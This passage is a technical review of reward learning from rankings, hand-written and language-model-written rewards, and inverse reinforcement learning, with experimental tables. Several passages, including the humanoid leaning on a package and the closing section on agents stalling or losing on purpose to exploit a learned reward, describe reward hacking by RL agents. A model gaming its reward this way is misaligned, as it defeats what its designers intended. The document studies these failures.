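Over the 12 datasets, the scores add up to 1,017 with the learned reward and 992 with the true one. But for each dataset, the researchers ranked the number of trajectories that had worked best in preliminary experiments. When the same percentage is used for every dataset, the total is 960 with all trajectories ranked, 987 with half, 971 with 10% and 963 with 5%. The learned reward was therefore about as good as the true one, but not better. It also needed very few rankings, since 5% of a Hopper dataset is only about 10 trajectories.

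The learned reward did clearly worse than the true reward in one case, which the averages don't show. On the medium-replay recordings of Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the score was 53 with the learned reward and 78 with the true one. Sestini and colleagues also tested a 3D video game in which the agent finds its way through a city. The scores there were 34.5 with the learned reward and 34.4 with the true one, but a constant reward led to 33.1, so this game is a weak test of the reward. On a set of robot-hand tasks, both rewards did badly, with total scores of 128 for the learned reward and 124 for the true one, compared with 707 for plain imitation. The learning algorithm was probably the cause, because a different algorithm raised the total for the learned reward to 588.

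In these experiments, Sestini and colleagues ranked the trajectories by true return instead of having people rank them. When they randomly moved 20% of the trajectories to different places in the ranking, the score on one Half Cheetah dataset fell only from 92.5 to 90.0.

Rewards learned from real human judgements can fall much further short of the true reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate Hopper reward to each of six people's ratings. Agents trained on these rewards reached an average return of about 1,000, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' transformer reward, trained on human labels, matched the true reward on running robots. However, the researchers did the rating themselves, and their agents learned from recordings, which probably gave the agents less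 opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

### Why can a learned reward work better than the true one?

Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on human feedback beat agents trained on the real reward in some tasks, and Early and colleagues saw something similar with their recurrent network. This can happen because an agent doesn't always find the best policy for its reward, so a slightly wrong reward that is easier to learn from can lead to better behaviour.

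One reason a learned reward can outperform the true one is the scale of its numbers. On the medium Half Cheetah recordings, the agent scored 55 with the learned reward and 48 with the true one. Sestini and colleagues found that the agent's value function, which estimates the discounted reward still to come, had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual discounted reward when they used the learned reward, but only 0.14 when they used the true one. When they rescaled the true reward to resemble the learned one, the agent improved. Since every Half Cheetah attempt has the same length, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best. A person could therefore have gained at least part of the learned reward's advantage by rescaling the hand-written reward.

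A learned reward can also act as shaping, by giving feedback on progress before the agent receives any true reward. Suppose an agent in a corridor gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the attempt, and the discount factor is 0.9. Its discounted return from heading straight there is 1 from one step away, 0.9 from two steps away and 0.81 from three. Let these numbers be the potentials Φ, with a potential of 0 at the goal itself. The shaping reward γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) for a move from three steps away to two is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. For a move in the wrong direction, from two steps away to three, it is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 ≈ −0.17. The agent can therefore learn from every wrong step, even before it first reaches the goal.

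Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why this helps. Many algorithms store a Q-value for each state and action, which estimates the return that will follow. Wiewiora compares an agent that receives the shaping reward with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(*s*) added to its Q-values. Given the same experience, both make identical updates, and under nearly all common rules for choosing actions, they are equally likely to take each action next. Shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of returns, and a bad potential can make those estimates worse. If the initial Q-values are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

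In their 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the potential-based form is necessary. Any other added reward may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment. To guarantee the same optimum as the true reward *r*, a learned reward r̂ would therefore have to satisfy, apart from a positive scaling factor,

$$\hat r(s, s') - r(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

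for some potential Φ and every possible move.

The T-REX loss does not enforce this condition, and a T-REX reward can rarely meet it. Suppose both rewards depend only on the current state *s*, and the agent can always stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state. The left side is then the same whether the agent stays or moves, so the right side must be too, which means neighbouring states have equal potentials. If the agent can get from any state to any other, the potential is the same everywhere, and T-REX can meet the condition only by recovering the true reward up to scale and an added constant.

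Suppose a network in the corridor example learns to score each state by how close it is to the goal, with the same values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and gives the goal itself a score of 1. These scores rank attempts sensibly, but they lead the agent to wait one step from the goal. Waiting there earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while entering the goal ends the attempt. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it rewards only the change in potential.

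A learned reward that fails the condition may still have the same best policy as the true reward in a particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. But checking whether a learned reward differs from the true reward only by such a change requires knowing the true reward.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested hand-written potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot. It sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but the results depended much less on how the designer scaled the shaping terms, so the terms were easier to tune.

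### How well do people write rewards for a new task?

*RLAF* includes a hand-crafted reward among its baselines, but the researchers who wrote that reward were also proposing the method it was compared with. Muslimani and colleagues instead asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to choose the weights in a reward for Lunar Lander. The reward was a weighted sum of eight features, such as the change in distance to the landing pad, the change in tilt, engine use, crashes and safe landings. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. The participants saw 15 of these comparisons and tried to find weights that agreed with them.

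Six of the participants also saw a number called the **Trajectory Alignment Coefficient** (TAC), which measures how well a reward agrees with a set of comparisons:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

*P* is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite orders. *X*<sub>0</sub> is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the number tied only by the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. For example, if the two rankings match on 16 of 20 pairs, are opposite on 3 and differ on 1 because only the reward ties it, the coefficient is 13/√(20 × 19) ≈ 0.67.

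Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each participant's final reward and measured how often the lander touched down on the pad. The success rate averaged 63% for participants who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who didn't. With so few people, these averages depend on a handful of rewards that worked almost every time or not at all. Without the coefficient, one participant's reward worked 99% of the time and the other four never worked. With it, three rewards worked at least 99% of the time and one never worked. The work was slow in both groups, averaging 44 to 50 adjustments per person.

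The published weights also show what went wrong. Of the five reward functions that never led to success, two rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad and one rewarded it for crashing. These look like simple sign errors, which anyone who checks the formula can spot.

### Learning the weights instead

Muslimani and colleagues turned the coefficient into a loss, **Soft-TAC**, so that a program could find the weights. For each pair, *y* is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second, and *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub> are the predicted returns:

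$$L = 1 - \text{average of } y \tanh\left(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\right).$$

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α determines how steeply. The researchers set α to 1. If there are no ties, the average approaches the coefficient as α grows.

The Soft-TAC loss differs from Bradley–Terry mainly in how it treats pairs that the reward gets badly wrong. If the predicted returns differ by 4 in the wrong direction, the Bradley–Terry gradient factor is 0.98, so the pair strongly affects the weights. The Soft-TAC factor is 0.001, so the pair has almost no influence. This helps when the label is wrong, but the reward may never learn from such a pair when the label is correct. The researchers prove that noisy labels leave the best reward unchanged as α grows without limit, provided some reward fits all the correct labels and each pair has less than a 50% chance of a wrong label. The second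 condition fails if a rater always makes the same mistake on certain pairs.

When the eight Lunar Lander weights were fitted to all 148 comparisons, the resulting agents succeeded 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with the Bradley–Terry loss, a difference that could be due to chance. The learned weights clearly beat those chosen by participants without the coefficient and were about as good as those chosen by participants who had it. However, the learned weights were based on nearly ten times as many comparisons as the participants had.

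Agents trained with Lunar Lander's default reward, also written by hand, succeeded every time. Yet the reward's coefficient was 0.62, lower than every learned reward's (0.80 to 0.88). This may be partly because the expert's comparisons covered more than landing on the pad. For example, when both landers failed, the expert preferred one that crashed quickly to one that wasted fuel by hovering first. The coefficient also doesn't cover how easily an agent can learn from a reward, or behaviour that the clips don't show.

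The researchers also tested Soft-TAC in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game whose default reward is a weighted sum of hand-written features. To teach fast driving, they learned only the weight on progress along the track and kept the other weights fixed. The labels were 1,429 comparisons of lap times. The table shows averages over 552 cars.

| Reward | Weight on progress | Lap time (seconds) | TAC |
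|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 | not reported |
| Learned with Bradley–Terry | 0.5 | 277.7 | 0.965 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | about 7 | 270.7 | 0.97 |

Soft-TAC's reward led to laps 5 seconds faster than the default reward did. But weights of 0.5 and 7 agreed with the labels almost equally well, so the comparisons did little to determine the weight. Muslimani and colleagues explain that the reward could not fit the labels of some pairs. These pairs kept the weight low with Bradley–Terry but had no effect with Soft-TAC, so the weight rose. A larger weight happened to work better here, and a person could have found this by trying a few values.

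Rankings are more useful for driving styles, since it is hard to write a formula for "aggressive". Experts ranked recorded races from most aggressive to most timid, and the researchers learned the weights for overtaking and collisions from these rankings. Cars trained to be aggressive averaged 24 collisions per race, those trained to be timid averaged 1, and those with the default reward averaged between 4 and 9, depending on the test. However, the timid reward had a coefficient of about −0.27, so it contradicted more labels than it matched. This may be because the researchers didn't allow the weights to change sign and kept the reward for progress, which favours fast cars.

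### Language models that write the reward

A language model can now write the formula and revise it after seeing the result. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called RDA that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 in this way:

1. The model splits a written instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards as computer code.
2. A separate agent trains on each candidate.
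3. The model watches videos of the agents, scores each subtask and describes what went wrong.
4. It revises the subtasks and the best candidate's code, and the cycle repeats, for five rounds in total.

The researchers compared RDA with the benchmarks' hand-written dense rewards and with Eureka, a 2023 method that revises its code using only numerical results. They measured success on 12 robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. They also had another language model, GPT-4.1, rate how closely the behaviour followed the instruction, then rescaled its ratings to between 0 and 1.

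| Reward | Arm: success | Arm: follows instruction | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | slightly above RDA | 0.47 |
| RDA | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

The language models had far more attempts than this suggests, because they could revise their rewards after each round while the human-written rewards stayed fixed. The ratings also come from a language model, so they may favour rewards that another language model revised using videos. But the difference in success on the humanoid tasks does not depend on those ratings.

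In one task, a humanoid was supposed to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its torso instead. The package still arrived, so the success rate didn't reveal the problem. Given the video, the model changed the code so that moving the package earned a reward only while both hands touched it. Over the five rounds of revision, the rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

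This process saves human work but uses a lot of computation. With four candidates per round, each arm task required 20 training runs of 50 million steps, or a billion steps in total. In a closer study of two tasks, reducing the number of candidates from eight to one lowered the success rate from 100% to 20%. RDA also works poorly when rewards for different subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it.

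### Cost, correction and what each reward leaves out

Learning from rankings requires less computation per attempt, because one fitted reward needs only one training run, but people must spend time making the judgements. Christiano and colleagues' raters took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, or 30 minutes to 5 hours in total per task. T-REX needed at most 66 comparisons per Atari game, but each one covered two complete playthroughs.

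Hand-written rewards are much easier to read and correct. If a racing car collides too often, the designer can raise the collision penalty and know exactly what has changed. T-REX's reward for Half Cheetah consists of five networks with about 680,000 parameters, and no single parameter represents collisions, posture or speed. To correct it, the designer has to collect more comparisons, fit the reward again and hope that nothing else gets worse. Lee and colleagues prefer code because it is easier to read and correct, and because of the computation needed to run large reward models in thousands of parallel simulations. But their experiments don't include a reward learned from rankings, so they don't show which approach produces better agents.

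A hand-written reward leaves out whatever the designer forgot or couldn't measure. RDA's code can check whether both hands touch the package because the simulator reports it, but a robot with only a camera may have no such signal. A person watching the video can still see that the robot is leaning on the package and rank the attempt lower. A learned reward leaves out anything that didn't vary in the ranked trajectories. If no demonstration includes a crash, the ranking provides no reason to avoid one, whereas a written crash penalty applies even if nobody has recorded a crash.

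Writing the reward by hand therefore makes most sense when the designer can measure success directly and some outcomes must never happen. A completion flag with potential-based shaping then has the right optimum by construction, anyone can inspect it, and a language model can draft and test the shaping terms. Lunar Lander's default reward shows that a good formula can beat a reward learned from 148 comparisons. Rankings work better when people recognise good behaviour but can't define it, as with aggressive driving. Designers can also combine the two by writing the features and learning their weights, as in Gran Turismo. The resulting reward stays readable, but it can't reward anything that the features don't measure.

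## How does it compare with the reward from inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from demonstrations, without a written formula or a ranking, but the agent's performance then usually depends on the demonstrator's. In the 2019 experiments with poor demonstrations, T-REX and D-REX beat IRL and imitation methods on most tasks. Later comparisons are more mixed, and the results depend heavily on the data.

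### Maximum-entropy IRL

Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy IRL in 2008. It assumes that a demonstrator chooses better actions more often than worse ones but makes some mistakes. In the version that Kim and colleagues describe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s* is proportional to e<sup>β*Q*(*s*, *a*)</sup>, where

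$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is roughly the value of taking *a* and then continuing to act in the same imperfect way, and *V*(*s*) is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values in *s*. The number β measures the demonstrator's skill. If two actions have Q-values that differ by 1, a demonstrator with β = 1 chooses the better one 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 chooses it 99% of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to actions instead of trajectories.

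The method looks for the reward that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, *r* = *w* · φ, and β is 1. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then

$$\Phi_D - \Phi_{\pi_w}.$$

Φ<sub>*D*</sub> contains the average discounted total of each feature in the demonstrations, and Φ<sub>π<sub>*w*</sub></sub> contains the same totals for the policy that the current reward produces. For one pair of trajectories, T-REX changes the weights in the direction

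$$(1 - P)\,(\Phi_{\text{better}} - \Phi_{\text{worse}}),$$

where *P* is the predicted probability of the correct order and the totals are undiscounted. Both methods raise the weights of features that are more common in the first term than in the second. In T-REX, both terms come from recordings. In IRL, the second term comes from the agent's own behaviour, so each change to the reward requires a new policy.

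The IRL gradient reaches zero when the agent's feature totals match the demonstrator's. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, equal totals mean equal returns, whatever the true weights are. For example, an agent that covers the same distance and uses the same effort as the demonstrator earns the same reward, but no more, whether effort counts a lot or a little.

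Maximum-entropy IRL can still correct random mistakes. If a demonstrator chooses the better action 73% of the time, the fitted reward favours that action, and an agent that fully maximises the reward will choose it every time. But a consistent mistake looks like a preference, so the reward favours it.

### GAIL and AIRL

Recomputing the policy after every change to the reward is too slow for large problems. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon avoided this in 2016 with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which improves the policy a little at a time. A second network, the discriminator *D*(*s*, *a*), estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrations and not from the agent. The objective is

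$$\min_\pi \max_D\; E_{\text{demo}}[\log D(s,a)] + E_\pi[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The entropy *H*(π) measures how varied the policy's actions are, and λ sets how much this counts. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment.
2. The discriminator learns to separate the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations.
3. The agent trains briefly with −log(1 − *D*) as its reward.

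If some behaviour is three times as common in the demonstrations as in the agent's attempts, the ideal discriminator assigns a probability of 0.75 that it came from the demonstrations, for a reward of 1.39. When the agent matches the demonstrations, the probability is 0.5 and the reward 0.69 everywhere, so the final discriminator contains no information about what makes behaviour good. GAIL also discourages the agent from outperforming the demonstrations. If they show Half Cheetah running at 1.8 metres per second, a robot running at 2.9 is easy to tell apart from them, so its reward is close to zero.

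Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, produces a reward that can outlast the training. It gives the discriminator a particular form:

$$D = \frac{e^{f(s,s')}}{e^{f(s,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here *g* is the learned reward and *h* acts as the potential in reward shaping. The agent receives log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which equals *f* − log π(*a* | *s*). After training, a designer can discard *h* and use *g* to train an agent in a changed environment. Like GAIL, AIRL alternates between training the discriminator and the policy, and it assumes that the demonstrations are close to optimal.

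### How rankings reduce ambiguity

Many rewards are consistent with the same demonstrations. The simplest is a reward of 0 everywhere, under which all behaviour is optimal, including every demonstration. This reward gives every trajectory the same return, so a strict ranking rules it out.

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove two propositions about this ambiguity. The first uses a task with one choice among three actions, whose true rewards are 10, 9 and −100. An expert always chooses the first, so IRL might infer rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Those are enough to imitate the expert, but if the first action stops working, the agent has no reason to prefer the second action to the disastrous third. A ranking of all three outcomes would give it one, but someone must first have tried the two worse actions. IRL can also reduce the ambiguity by observing the demonstrator in several environments,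 and Brown and colleagues cite a proof by Amin and Singh that few are needed.

The second proposition measures ambiguity as a volume. The reward is again *w* · φ, with the size of *w* limited to 1. If policy *A* is at least as good as policy *B*, then

$$w \cdot (\Phi_A - \Phi_B) \ge 0,$$

which cuts the set of possible weights in half. Knowing the optimal policy gives one such constraint for each alternative policy. A complete ranking of policies includes all of these constraints and adds more, so it never leaves a larger volume.

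Suppose there are two features and three policies. *A* produces one unit of the first feature, *B* produces one unit of the second, and *C* produces neither.

| What we know | Constraints on the weights | Share of rewards left |
|---|---|---|
| *A* is the best | *w*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *w*<sub>2</sub>, *w*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0 | 37.5% |
| *A* beats *B*, and *B* beats *C* | *w*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *w*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0 | 12.5% |
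| *B* beats *C* | *w*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0 | 50% |

The first two rows illustrate the proposition. The third is closer to the situation T-REX is designed for, where nobody has demonstrated the best policy. A ranking of the two poor policies leaves more ambiguity than a single optimal demonstration does. The proposition therefore shows that a ranking adds information to an optimal demonstration, but it does not show that ranked poor demonstrations are more informative than good unranked ones.

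### Why real rankings are not random constraints

Brown and colleagues also estimate how quickly comparisons reduce ambiguity. For any comparison, the weights *w* and −*w* predict opposite orders, so half of all possible rewards get it wrong. If each new comparison is random and rules out half of the wrong rewards that remain, then removing *x* per cent of them takes

$$k = \log_2\left(\frac{1}{1 - x/100}\right)$$

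comparisons. That is about 3.3 for 90% and 6.6 for 99%. The derivation assumes that there are finitely many possible rewards, that almost all of them are wrong, and that the supply of different comparisons is very large.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample random constraints on the true reward in practice. Comparisons from a real ranking overlap. Twelve ranked trajectories make 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours already imply the other 55. Even the comparisons between neighbours may repeat one another. In the earlier example with states *x*, *y* and *z*, every better trajectory had fewer *x*s and more *z*s than the worse one, in the same proportion, so all three comparisons impose the same constraint. They remove half of the possible rewards, whereas three random constraints would remove seven-eighths. Demonstrations from a robot that gradually learns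 to run faster are likely to have a similar problem. Snippets give more varied constraints, but some of their labels are wrong.

The remaining rewards can also differ widely even when their volume is small. The last hidden layer of the Atari reward network has 64 units, so its output is a weighted sum of 64 features. Shrinking a 64-dimensional set by 7% in every direction reduces its volume by 99%. Seven random comparisons could therefore remove 99% of the possible rewards and still leave the weights almost as uncertain as before.

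### When the likelihood favours the wrong reward

The earlier three-action example from Kim and colleagues shows how fitting a ranking can go wrong even if the best demonstrator is optimal. Only the first action has any true reward. One demonstrator always picks the first action, two pick it 5% of the time and the second action otherwise, and the fourth always picks the third action. In the data, each of the first three demonstrators beats the fourth.

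The learned rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1. Any reward for the third action would make all three comparisons less likely, so the best fit gives it 0. That leaves *t* for the first action and 1 − *t* for the second. The demonstrator who always picks the first action has an expected reward of *t*, and the two who mostly pick the second have 0.05*t* + 0.95(1 − *t*) = 0.95 − 0.9*t*. With σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), the loss is

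$$L(t) = -2\log\sigma(0.95 - 0.9t) - \log\sigma(t).$$

| Reward for the first and second actions | Loss with the three comparisons | Loss with all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.35 | 3.90 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.42 | 2.81 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.65 | 2.30 |

With three comparisons, the loss is lowest when the second action gets all the reward. The last column adds the two missing comparisons, which are between the best demonstrator and each of the middle ones. With all five, the correct reward has the lowest loss.

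The missing comparisons matter more than the limit on the total reward. Without the limit, there is no single best fit, because scaling up a reward that gets all three comparisons right always lowers the loss. But gradient descent still favours the second action. One step of size 1 from zero gives rewards of 0.55, 0.95 and −1.5, and the second action stays ahead as training continues. The example also ranks demonstrators by their average performance, whereas T-REX ranks individual trajectories.

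Maximum-entropy IRL has a similar weakness, as Kim and colleagues also prove. Suppose there are two actions, one demonstrator picks the right one 99% of the time, and two others always pick the wrong one. If the method assumes β = 1 for all three, the right action makes up only 33% of the choices in its data, so it gives the wrong action a reward 0.7 higher. Assigning the bad demonstrators a lower β helps, but enough of them will still outweigh the good one. A ranking that puts the good demonstrator first would solve this problem.

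Kim and colleagues propose an alternative that uses an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. It keeps only the rewards consistent with every bound, which they call the feasible reward set. This recovers the right answer in the three-action example, but there the bound for the best demonstrator is 0. That bound implies that the first action is optimal, which is more information than even a complete ranking provides.

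### The 2019 comparisons

Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with GAIL and with behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which learns from demonstrations that don't include actions. BCO uses random behaviour to learn which action leads from one observation to the next. It uses this to guess the demonstrator's actions, then trains a policy to copy them. The table shows the distance each robot travelled, in metres.

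| Robot and demonstrations | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, worst 9 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Half Cheetah, worst 12 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| Half Cheetah, worst 24 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 |

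T-REX went furthest in six of the eight cases. It also beat both alternatives in all the Atari games except Hero. The next table also includes the D-REX experiments, in which GAIL learned from different and mostly better demonstrations.

| Game | T-REX | BCO | GAIL, T-REX paper | D-REX | GAIL, D-REX paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,336 | 568 | 356 | 7,220 | 1,778 |
| Breakout | 221 | 13 | 0.3 | 95 | 0.3 |
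| Enduro | 587 | 8 | 0.3 | 248 | 62 |
| Hero | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −2 | −21 | −21 | −10 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 32,346 | 150 | 0 | 22,544 | 738 |
| Seaquest | 747 | 0 | 0 | 801 | 554 |
| Space Invaders | 1,033 | 88 | 370 | 1,123 | 365 |

On the two robots in the D-REX paper, D-REX had a higher average return than GAIL on Half Cheetah (973 versus 85) but a lower one on Hopper (2,072 versus 2,700). The Hopper result is uncertain because returns varied widely between attempts and each average comes from only 20 attempts by the best of three agents.

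GAIL's Hopper agents also outperformed their demonstrations in the T-REX experiments, covering 8.1 metres when the best demonstration covered 3.7. Imitation alone doesn't explain this. The reason may be that GAIL's reward, −log(1 − *D*), is positive on every step and a Hopper attempt ends when the robot falls. The agent can collect more reward by staying upright. A Half Cheetah attempt always lasts 1,000 steps, so the agent can't gain reward by lasting longer, and there GAIL did much worse than the best demonstration.

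### Were the comparisons fair?

T-REX used information that the other methods lacked. Its rankings came from the true returns, and in the robot tasks its agent also received part of the true reward, the penalty for large torques. However, GAIL received the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX did not use.

The choice of demonstrations also affects the comparison. On the robots, GAIL learned from the full mixture, including the worst attempts, while BCO learned from only the best one. On Atari, GAIL was very sensitive to poor demonstrations. Brown and colleagues therefore trained it on 10 recordings from the version of the demonstrator that had produced the best recording, which gave GAIL some of the benefit of the ranking.

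GAIL is also a weak baseline on Atari. Brown and colleagues tuned it on expert demonstrations of Breakout and Pong, yet it scored close to the minimum in both games when it learned from the poorer demonstrations. An agent given a constant reward of 1 per step beat the T-REX paper's GAIL agents in six of the seven games with scores for both. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar methods failed on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. The Atari scores are therefore better evidence that discriminators are hard to train on screen images than that rankings are valuable.

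D-REX gives a cleaner comparison because it ranks its own trajectories and learns from the same kind of data as GAIL, demonstrations with actions. On Atari, it also had the recordings of a player doing nothing. Its win on Half Cheetah is the best evidence that an agent can learn more from ranked trajectories than from imitation. It was also more reliable on Atari, where its worst score was higher than GAIL's in every game except Pong (800 against 260 in Seaquest, for example).

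### Newer comparisons

Shah and colleagues ran T-REX, GAIL and AIRL with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and nearly the same settings. Each simulated task had 100 demonstrations from a partly trained agent, and people provided another set for Lunar Lander. They also tested a version of T-REX that learns only the weights of hand-written features, such as the lander's tilt and speed. Their own method trains the agent to beat the demonstrations on all of these features by a margin. The table shows average true returns, with the online version of their method in the last column.

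| Task | Demonstrations | T-REX | T-REX with given features | AIRL | GAIL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 199 | 199 | 15 | 200 | 198 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | −171 | 195 | −416 | 256 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 11 | 601 | 1,470 |
| Half Cheetah | 686 | 1,017 | 1,535 | 768 | 1,595 | 1,591 |
| Walker2d | 891 | 20 | 90 | −3 | 489 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander, human players | 173 | −569 | −310 | −197 | −254 | 193 |

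GAIL clearly beat the original T-REX on four of the six sets of demonstrations, tied with it on Cartpole and lost only on Hopper. AIRL did worse than T-REX on everything except the human data. The new method had the advantage of being given in advance the features that matter and the fact that lower values are better. T-REX improved on most tasks when it was given the features too.

The data may explain why T-REX did worse here than in 2019. For each simulated task, all 100 demonstrations came from one policy, so a good attempt differed from a bad one mostly by chance. In the original experiments, the demonstrations came from successive stages of training, and the differences between them showed how to improve. The demonstrations here were also sorted into only four levels of quality instead of being fully ranked.

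The experiments also show that an agent can lose desirable parts of the demonstrated behavior when it stops imitating. On Cartpole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, the T-REX agent balanced the pole almost perfectly but moved the cart much more than the demonstrators had. GAIL's agent was far more likely than T-REX's to match or beat a demonstration on every feature at once. A demonstrator who cared about smooth movement might prefer GAIL's agent, even though the two agents had almost the same return.

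GAIL does badly when good and bad demonstrations are mixed. *Imitating the Imperfect* tested this with six demonstrators, whose recordings mixed steps from a well-trained policy and a poor one. The well-trained policy supplied between 10% and 90% of each demonstrator's steps, and half overall. The paper's method used the differences between demonstrators to learn to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart.

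| Task | GAIL, good steps only | GAIL, all steps | New method, all steps | Well-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,660 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 6,766 |
| Half Cheetah | 9,278 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 294 | 77 | 305 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 3,703 | 949 | 3,959 | 5,639 |

On Ant, GAIL's return on the full data was close to the poor policy's return of 1,266. The new method achieved 5,932 even when the well-trained policy supplied only 10% of the steps. An expert checked only five steps to establish which of the two groups was the good one, and checking a single step worked about as well. But the new method never surpassed the well-trained policy. The experiments show that sorting the data helps imitation, but they didn't include T-REX or D-REX, so they don't show that sorting works better than learning from a ranking.

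Kim and colleagues tested demonstrators who are equally skilled overall but good at different things. In a grid with 20 shortcut portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of optimal under the learned reward, so a gap of 0 is best. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.04 with the feasible-set method but only from 0.56 to 0.55 with maximum-entropy IRL. Ranking the demonstrators would add little here, because none is clearly better than the others. Kim and colleagues report that the ranking method did worse than both, but they give no figures.

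### Which data favour which method?

With a few demonstrations from someone who does the task well, imitation or IRL is the natural choice, because a ranking of nearly equal attempts contains little information. GAIL keeps the agent close to behaviour that is known to work. AIRL is attractive if the reward has to carry over to a changed environment, but it did poorly in the 2025 comparison, so it is worth testing against GAIL first.

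T-REX makes the most sense when the demonstrations range from bad to mediocre and the better ones show the direction of improvement. This was the case in the Half Cheetah experiments, where T-REX beat GAIL by a factor of at least five. T-REX can also learn from videos that don't record the demonstrator's actions. If nobody can rank the demonstrations, D-REX is an option, provided the demonstrator's actions are available and the agent can safely behave at random.

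If the data mix good and bad behaviour, separating out the good part and imitating it may be enough. Rankings become more valuable when even the best part isn't good enough. When the demonstrators are specialists with different strengths, it is better to rank individual attempts at each part of the task than to rank the people, because an overall ranking hides what each of them does well.

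## What goes wrong when an agent optimises the learned reward?

A reward that ranks recorded attempts correctly can still produce a bad agent, because training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour that the reward overrates. This can happen for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The rankings may not determine every part of the reward that affects the agent's behaviour, or the network may rely on a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour. The agent may also reach states unlike any in the recordings, and people may not judge attempts as the loss assumes.

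### The missing zero point

Comparisons between snippets of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point, so an ordinary step could be worth 0.1 or −0.1. This matters when the agent can end an attempt early or prolong it, because steps that never happen count as 0.

Suppose there are three ways to play a game. The table shows the undiscounted return of each under three rewards that differ only by a constant.

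| Behaviour | Steps | Average score per step | Return | Return with 0.08 less per step | Return with 0.2 less per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses on purpose | 10 | −0.10 | −1 | −1.8 | −3 |
| Plays well and finishes | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 2 | −10 |
| Plays worse and stalls | 1,000 | 0.06 | 60 | −20 | −140 |

The agent should stall if it optimises the original scores. Subtracting 0.08 from the score at each step should make it play well and finish, while subtracting 0.2 should make it lose as fast as it can. All three rewards have the same loss on every pair of equally long snippets.

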